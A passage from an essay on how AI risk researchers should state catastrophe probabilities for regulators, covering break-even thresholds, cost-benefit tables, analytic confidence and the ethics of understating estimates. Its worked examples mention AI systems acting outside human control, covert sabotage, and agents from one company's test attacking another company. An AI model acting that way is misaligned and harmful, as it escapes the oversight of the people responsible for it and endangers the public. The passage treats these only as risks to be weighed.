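Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove varied from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His work suggests at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

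The 1% risk is an assumption, which Jones chose partly because it is lower than many researchers' estimates. His model also gives a break-even threshold, below which the best amount to spend is zero. With his other main assumptions unchanged, that threshold is a risk of about a third of 1% over the decade. AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk at 3% by 2100, which is about 0.4% per decade if spread evenly. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, or about 0.05% per decade. By Jones's model, only the experts should want to spend money on the problem.

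In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade.

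They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion.

To break even, the package would need to lower the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the assumed total. That seems achievable, but Shulman and Thornley base their figure of 0.1 points on a thought experiment, not on evidence about each measure. They ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points.

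Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics. AI safety research and governance might cost up to $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This is a strong argument for funding research but a much weaker one for restricting AI companies, since a restriction could cost far more than $10 billion.

### Someone still has to judge the risk

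A threshold doesn't show whether the real risk is above it. For the $2 billion rule, somebody has to decide whether the chance of a million deaths is more or less than 1 in 710 a year, and the published forecasts don't settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 0.3% chance of a far deadlier catastrophe by 2030, which is about 1 in 1,500 a year, so the chance of a million deaths could be above or below 1 in 710.

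Comparing a risk with a threshold is still easier than estimating it. Farber accepts that someone who can't say whether a risk is 15% may be able to say that it is at least 10%. An official who is sure that the yearly risk is above 1% can approve the rule without deciding how far above.

Officials who are unsure of the baseline risk can go wrong by asking only whether it is probably above the threshold. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the baseline is 1 in 10,000 a year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 50. The risk is probably far below the threshold of 1 in 710, but the weighted average is about 1 in 480, so the rule is worth its cost. Farber warns about this error. It matters more for catastrophes than for most risks because much of the expected harm comes from unlikely possibilities.

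Farber's preferred remedies include expert elicitation, which would involve people from outside the agency in judging the probability. A researcher who offers a threshold may therefore still have to help with that judgment. The threshold narrows the task, because the experts only have to judge whether the probability is above or below it.

### The share that a rule removes

The weakest number in the formula is usually *e*. Nobody has measured how much any rule reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the figure of one tenth in the example is a guess. These are the baselines that the $2 billion rule would need under other guesses:

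| Share of the risk removed | Yearly baseline needed, a million deaths | Yearly baseline needed, $100 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 71 | The rule can't break even |
| 10% | 1 in 710 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 in 3,550 | 4% |

Published assumptions differ far more than this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI companies, includes a rule under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% in one scenario (*e* ≈ 0.47) and from 25% to 10% in another (*e* = 0.6). The first pair of figures comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the paper describes them as judgments, not estimates.

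Jones is much more pessimistic about what money can achieve. In his main case, spending $2 billion a year for ten years would remove only about 0.02% of the risk. He models general spending, and a well-designed rule might achieve more per dollar. Even so, 60% is about 3,000 times as large as 0.02%, and that difference is much larger than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about the risk itself.

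When people disagree this much about *e*, a researcher can report the break-even risk reduction, *C*/*L*, which doesn't depend on *e*. The official still has to judge whether the rule would lower the yearly risk by 1 in 7,100, and that depends on both the baseline and *e*. But the researcher avoids presenting a threshold that contains a guess as if it were plain arithmetic. If an agency already has a baseline it trusts, the researcher can solve for *e* instead. With a baseline of 1 in 1,000 a year and a loss of a million deaths, the $2 billion rule would have to remove about 14% of the risk to break even. People who know how companies test and monitor their models can at least discuss whether a particular audit requirement would do that.

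### Benefits that a rule delays

The cost *C* normally covers what companies spend to comply, and perhaps what the government spends on enforcement. A rule that slows AI down may also delay new medicines and other benefits, which are harder to count. Suppose the delay leads to 1,000 deaths a year that new treatments would have prevented. At $14.2 million each, those deaths add $14.2 billion to the rule's $2 billion cost, and the necessary baseline rises from 1 in 710 to about 1 in 88.

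Jones's calculation leaves this out because he assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, he weighed faster economic growth from AI against a one-time risk that it kills everyone. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Together, the two papers support spending on safety more clearly than they support delaying AI.

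An agency that can't estimate the cost of delay can apply the break-even method to that cost, as Circular A-4 allows. Suppose officials believe that the rule would lower the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 2,000. Its benefit is then $7.1 billion a year, which leaves $5.1 billion after the known cost. The rule remains worthwhile unless the delay causes more than about 360 deaths a year, or an equal amount of other harm. People who study drug development may be able to judge whether that is likely.

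### When the loss is large enough to justify anything

If the catastrophe is human extinction, the formula makes almost any rule look worthwhile. Eight billion deaths at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. The $2 billion rule then breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 57 million. A rule costing $2 trillion a year, more than 6% of US output, would need to lower that chance by only 1 in 57,000.

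No one can tell a reduction of 1 in 57 million from no reduction, or from a small increase. A pause in American AI development might lower the risk by giving researchers more time, or raise it by letting a less careful developer get ahead. If both effects are tiny and nobody knows which is larger, multiplying them by $114 quadrillion doesn't help an official choose, and supporters of opposite policies could each claim that theirs meets the threshold.

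Counting people who are not yet born makes the problem worse. Shulman and Thornley think a government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to accept extreme costs today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley recommend counting only the benefits that ordinary cost-benefit analysis includes. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since the $114 quadrillion figure already counts only people alive today. Their own argument avoids the problem mainly because it relies on a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is large enough for people to argue about.

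Another answer is to set a limit on the loss. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics in a footnote. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, or about 1% a year, so preventive measures would need to cut the risk by a fifth. They think this is easy to achieve, and the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an event that has never happened.

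A researcher can do something similar for AI by reporting thresholds for several losses. For the rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk, they would be:

| What the rule is meant to prevent | Yearly risk reduction needed | Yearly baseline needed |
|---|---|---|
| An incident costing $1 billion | Two incidents prevented a year | Twenty incidents a year |
| Damage of $100 billion | 2 percentage points | 20% |
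| A million deaths | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 710 |
| A pandemic as costly to the US as Covid-19 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 5.7 million |

The first two rows show that the rule is hard to justify by financial losses alone. The pandemic row is a more useful comparison. The rule would be worth its cost if AI systems helped someone cause such a pandemic about an eighth as often as pandemics that bad have occurred. A biosecurity specialist could comment on that rate without having a view on extinction.

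The last row shows why the dispute over extinction probabilities may matter less than it seems. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, nearly 300 times the baseline risk needed for the rule to break even. The superforecasters and the more worried AI experts should therefore both support the rule if they accept that it removes a tenth of the risk. A sceptic would do better to question the one-tenth reduction, or whether the formula applies to extinction, than to argue for a lower probability.

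Limiting the loss also creates a problem, because an official who considers nothing worse than a million deaths will undervalue a rule that mainly prevents something worse. This is another form of Farber's problem with unlikely disasters. The table should therefore include the extinction row, but a rule that passes only in that row needs better evidence that it would reduce the risk at all.

Reporting several thresholds also makes it less likely that one will become an anchor or that a journalist will report it as the researcher's estimate. Another entry in Sunstein's appendix may show a threshold anchoring an agency's judgment. In 2011 transport officials proposed a rule on loading and unloading tanker trucks that carry hazardous materials. They calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented about 40% of the relevant incidents at the affected firms. They then judged, from published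 studies and expert opinion, that 40% was a reasonable assumption. The match may be a coincidence, but an agency can guard against anchoring by asking its experts to estimate a rule's effectiveness before telling them the break-even threshold.

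## Writing the estimate so that it can be used and checked

A researcher who decides to give an estimate should put it in writing, ideally in a comment on a proposed rule. The economists, lawyers and journalists who read it later can't ask what the researcher meant, so the definitions have to be in the text.

### The steps

1. Name the event and its smallest size. An official can check "more than a million deaths worldwide" but not "catastrophic harm". If the definition joins several harms with "or", give each one its own probability.
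2. Give the period as two dates, so that "by the end of 2031" can't turn into "the next decade".
3. State what you assume companies and governments will do if the agency doesn't adopt the rule.
4. Give the risk reduction as well as the baseline, and explain how the rule would bring it about.
5. Give a range and say what it covers.
6. Set out the sources and the reasoning, and mark which figures are measurements and which are your own judgment.
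7. Say what evidence would raise or lower the figure, and when you expect to have it.

Saeri and colleagues had trouble defining events for their Delphi survey. They first counted any financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic, but some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. The next level down still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. They warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

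Researchers often don't state what their estimates assume about the rest of the world. Leahy and Gabe want a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human mental work). In *lying is cowardice not strategy*, they write that there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if development doesn't stop. A commenter pointed out that this could mean stopping today or at any time. A person could reasonably put the danger below 10% if developers stop in five years and far above 10% if they never do.

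The researcher should explain how the rule would reduce risk, so that other people can question each step. Suppose a rule requires outside audits, and the researcher expects auditors to catch a quarter of dangerous models and companies to fix 40% of those. If each dangerous model adds about the same risk, the rule removes a tenth of the risk from dangerous models. An experienced auditor can say whether a quarter is realistic, though they may have no opinion about the probability of catastrophe.

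Any recommendation should go in a separate paragraph from the estimate. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider urged scientists to tell their audiences that the possible outcomes and their likelihoods are scientific questions, while what to do about them is a choice about values. He also asked scientists to distinguish objective from subjective probabilities and to give the scientific basis for each.

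### Why equal probabilities can deserve different weight

A political analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study found the race even, or because the analyst hasn't studied the race at all. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) uses this example to separate probability from confidence, which is how sound analysts believe the basis for their judgment is. The paper divides confidence into three parts, and the table shows how they apply to two invented estimates of 4%.

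| Part of confidence | 4% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cost $100 billion by the end of 2031 | 4% chance that AI outside human control kills a million people by then |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence: how far the judgment rests on facts about the case and not on prior assumptions | Records of past attacks and test results for current models | A few incidents, and mostly judgment |
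| Range of reasonable opinion: the probabilities that sensible people could defend | 2% to 8% | 0.1% to 20% |
| Responsiveness to new information: how far more study is likely to change the judgment, given the time and money available | Tests due in three months could halve or double it | No planned study is likely to change it much |

In classical decision theory, the expected benefit depends only on the probability and size of the loss, so the quality of the evidence makes no difference. Friedman and Zeckhauser think evidence quality matters for two reasons. Many people believe that a government shouldn't impose costs without concrete evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to extinction forecasts on the same grounds. And if better evidence is coming, an official has a reason to wait.

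Two presidents had to decide whether to act or wait for more evidence. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria belonged to a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the programme's other parts, so the director of the CIA reported the judgment to President Bush with low confidence. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, and analysts could keep watching it. Bush decided not to strike. Intelligence officials agreed less about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama ordered the raid in the spring of 2011, when analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more and bin Laden might leave at any time.

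An official can't justify delay just by calling an AI estimate speculative, because the estimate may be equally speculative a year later. Delay makes more sense for the cyberattack estimate in the table, unless the developer plans to release its model before the tests finish.

Officials seem to respond to these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue, and varied the probability and each part of confidence. All three parts of confidence affected the answers, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness had about twice as much effect on willingness to wait as on any other answer. Even when more study was unlikely to help, officials were more willing to wait if the analysts disagreed (an average of 5.01 on a seven-point scale)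 than if they mostly agreed (4.31). Short hypothetical cases can't show how much such statements would matter in a real rulemaking, but a researcher needs only three sentences to include them.

Those sentences are better than a label such as "high confidence", which US intelligence agencies used in 2002 for their judgment that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Readers couldn't tell whether the analysts thought this was 90% likely, or thought it was 60% likely and mostly agreed with one another.

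The same distinctions help a researcher explain a range. "Between 1% and 20%" could cover the estimates that informed people can defend today, or the values that the researcher's own estimate might reach after another year of evidence. A range that reflects only the sampling error in a survey is too narrow for either purpose. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* defines uncertainty more broadly, as all the limits in available knowledge that affect the range and probability of possible answers.

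### One probability and three results

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over five years, and a rule costing $2 billion a year would remove a tenth of the risk. Because the cost is yearly, the probability has to be yearly too. If the chance *q* is the same every year, the chance of getting through all five years safely is (1 − *q*)⁵, which must equal 90%. Therefore:

*q* = 1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 2.1%

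Dividing a 10% chance over five years by five gives 2% a year, which is close enough. Division is too inaccurate for larger probabilities, since a 50% chance over five years is 12.9% a year, not 10%. If the danger grows as models improve, the yearly chance will start below the average and end above it, so the researcher should give separate figures for the early and late years.

The rule lowers the yearly chance by a tenth of 2.1%, or about 0.21 percentage points. Its benefit depends on what the 10% refers to.

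| Event with a 10% chance over five years | Loss | Yearly benefit of the rule | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of $100 billion and no deaths | $100 billion | $0.2 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| A million deaths, at $13 million each | $13 trillion | $27 billion | $25 billion |
| A million deaths worldwide, of which the agency counts only the 4% or so in the United States | $540 billion | $1.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |

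The table values a life at $13 million. Using the US Department of Transportation's slightly higher figure of $14.2 million would raise the benefit in the second row to about $30 billion and leave the third row negative. The rule and the probability are the same in every row, so whether the rule is worth its cost depends only on the definition.

Now suppose the 10% refers to a million deaths *or* $100 billion in damage, much as in the Delphi study. The agency can't calculate the benefit without knowing how the 10% divides between the two. If *s* is the share that belongs to the deadly event, the yearly benefit in billions of dollars is:

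0.0021 × [13,000 × *s* + 100 × (1 − *s*)]

This equals the $2 billion cost when *s* is about 7%, so the rule costs more than it is worth if the deadly event accounts for a smaller share of the 10%. The calculation still treats every financial disaster as a loss of exactly $100 billion, although the study's top category ran from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A researcher can avoid the problem by giving a separate probability for each harm and a typical loss as well as the minimum.

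### The same submission in four forms

The samples below concern an audit rule with the cost and effect used above. The researcher's estimates are invented.

As a single probability:

> I estimate a 10% chance that AI systems acting outside human control will kill more than a million people worldwide between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031, if the agency does not adopt the audit rule and companies keep their present safeguards. The rule would reduce that risk by about a tenth, to 9%, because I expect auditors to catch a quarter of dangerous models and companies to fix 40% of those. These numbers are my own judgments. I would lower the 10% to 5% if the next two generations of models passed independent tests for covert sabotage.

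An agency could use this to enter one benefit, $27 billion a year. But a rule this large needs a formal analysis of probabilities, and analysts can't build that from one figure. Without the sentence about audits, they couldn't enter any benefit.

As a range:

> On the same assumptions, I put the chance of this event at between 1% and 20%, with 10% as my best estimate. The range covers the estimates I think informed people can defend today. The chance is 1% if companies notice dangerous behaviour before release without outside help, and 20% if they usually miss it. The rule would remove between 1% and 20% of the risk, most likely 10%.

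The agency could enter low, central and high benefits of about $0.3 billion, $27 billion and $113 billion a year, or run a simulation across the ranges. The analysts could also see when the rule's costs would exceed its benefits. If the baseline risk is only 1%, the rule has to remove about 8% of that risk to cover its cost.

As a break-even threshold:

> At $13 million per life, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of this event by at least 1 in 6,500 a year. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it pays for itself only if the chance of the event without the rule is at least 0.8% over the five years. I don't give my own estimate of that chance. Published expert estimates for related events range from 0.3% for a far deadlier catastrophe to 21.5% for one that may be purely financial.

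The agency could report this as a threshold analysis beside the unquantified benefits. It would have no dollar figure for the benefit, and officials would have to explain why they think the real risk is above or below 0.8%.

In words:

> AI systems acting outside human control could kill more than a million people within five years. AI agents from one company's internal test have already attacked another company, and current tests can't rule out far greater damage from more capable models. Auditors would see evidence that companies now keep private.

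The agency could list this in the table of unquantified effects, with its size, its irreversibility and the evidence for it. But the agency would still have no figure to compare with the cost of $2 billion a year, and the passage doesn't help it judge likelihood.

A researcher can combine these forms. The range and the threshold work well together, because an official who rejects the researcher's 10% can still compare another estimate with the 0.8% threshold.

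### Protecting the estimate from misuse

Journalists seem to keep a range when it fits into a single phrase, though this is a guess from a few examples. Scribner's list of p(doom) values omits several definitions but keeps Amodei's and Hinton's ranges. Researchers should therefore state the whole range in the same sentence as the event and the period, and avoid phrases such as "up to 20%", which someone can quote alone. A determined opponent or supporter could still quote only one end of the range.

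A panel's figure is harder to dismiss as one person's opinion and depends less on anyone's employer. But an official can't question the reasoning behind an average as they could question one person's. The panel's members may have disagreed about the point that matters, and Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged most over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. The question put to a panel also rarely matches the proposed rule. An individual researcher can answer the exact question and defend each step, but is easier to attack personally. The researcher could give the panel's figure first, then their own, and explain the difference.

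What happened to the Reactor Safety Study's summary gives researchers good reason to write their own. Schneider suggested backing up brief statements with longer ones, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. For a rulemaking, researchers could write one paragraph, a two-page summary and a technical appendix, all using the same definition of the event.

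A public correction puts the accurate quotation on record, but it may not stop people from repeating the misquotation. In March 1996 Julian Simon, a critic of environmental warnings, wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that Schneider had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor of the mistake after the issue was in print, and the newsletter let Schneider publish the whole passage, from a 1989 magazine interview. Schneider recalled that in a television debate several months earlier he had already objected to Simon's use of the interview. An AI researcher should keep the full submission at a permanent public address, and correct supporters who exaggerate the estimate as quickly as opponents who belittle it.

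At a hearing, the researcher needs an answer short enough to finish without being interrupted. One based on the sample range might be: "I'd put the chance of more than a million deaths by the end of 2031 somewhere between 1% and 20% if you pass nothing new. That is my judgment, and some good forecasters would go lower. But if the audit rule removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth its cost even at 1%." This takes about twenty seconds to say and ends with the decision the regulator faces.

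### Whether to withhold or lower an estimate

In the 1989 interview, Schneider described a "double ethical bind". He said scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to prevent disasters. Preventing disasters takes public support and therefore media coverage, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about doubts. He said each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both.

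Schneider later explained that he had been criticising the demands of brief interviews, not recommending exaggeration, and that his critics usually left out the hope he expressed at the end of the passage. His complaint is fair, but the full passage still contains the words "we have to", so someone who reads it accurately could find it troubling. One of his remedies was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. An AI researcher might compare a costly safety rule to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

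AI researchers who talk to officials may be tempted to understate the danger instead. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay, who had interviewed people working on AI policy, believed that many of them worried most about an AI takeover but talked about biological weapons because officials would take that more seriously. They feared losing credibility, and that a clumsy warning from one group would make officials dismiss a better proposal from another. The commenter had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who had lost credibility this way, and conceded that the people working on policy knew government far better than outsiders did.

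Leahy and Gabe argue that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention, and makes it harder for others to speak openly. One critic replied that most people don't call an omission a lie. The critic also saw nothing dishonest in supporting a second-best policy. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 as long as they don't conceal their preference.

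An omission can mislead readers, depending on what else the researcher says. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) discusses a case in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave incomplete figures for sea-level rise because it was uncertain how the ice sheets would behave. Some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result. An AI researcher would create the same problem by giving an agency dollar losses for cyberattacks and leaving out loss of control, because the total would look complete. If the researcher has an estimate for the missing part but thinks it too weak to use, the submission should at least state what was left out.

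Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as valuable in themselves and others as means that scientists may trade against one another. Precision seems the easiest to give up. A researcher who believes the probability is 10% can give a range of 1% to 20% without misleading anyone, but writing 2% would be dishonest.

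Researchers have less room to stay silent when an official asks them directly. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, how great a risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know and recommended outside tests and audits. One commenter on the essay thought this didn't reflect Matheny's real views, while another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Neither could know what Matheny believed, and "I don't know" is the accurate answer for many people. A researcher who does have an estimate can decline to give it by saying, "I have a personal figure, but I don't think it is reliable enough for this decision, and here is why." The official then knows that an estimate exists and can ask again.

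The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, takes the most permissive view of these duties. He argues from the case of climate science that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that insisting on these virtues is politically dangerous. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as allowing scientists to lie to sustain public trust, and rejects that position. Researchers who testify or submit comments have asked officials to rely on what they say, which is a strong reason to side with Kelsall. But even John says scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", which suggests asserting something because one wants others to believe it. A researcher who gives a low number to seem credible appears to break even that rule.

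Lowering the number can also change the decision. If the researcher in the worked example believes 10% but writes 2%, the calculated benefit for a million deaths falls from $27 billion a year to about $5 billion. An agency would then reject a stricter rule that costs $10 billion and has the same effect on risk, even though the researcher's 10% estimate would justify it. If several experts lower their answers because they worry about how a higher number would look, the panel's average will fall too, and officials will wrongly conclude that the experts agree the danger is low.

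A researcher can honestly report a lower figure than their own analysis suggests. If their analysis suggests 10% but equally careful people say 1%, they may give both views equal weight and report the average, 5.5%, along with the two original figures. The lower figure is honest if the researcher would also use it to make a private decision.

It is unclear whether understating the danger works. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, describes a dinner where guests trying to persuade an elected official would say only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years. Soares also reports that five of the seven national security professionals he and his co-author approached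 strongly praised their blunt book about AI danger. Soares chose these examples himself, and most of the elected officials they contacted declined to comment.

A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, thinks a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thinks the bill was already too mild to be believed, since nobody who expected extinction would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. So a researcher who softens an estimate makes it less accurate without any demonstrated gain in influence. Baruch Fischhoff warns in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that experts who are too hesitant may also be ignored in favor of people who overstate their claims.
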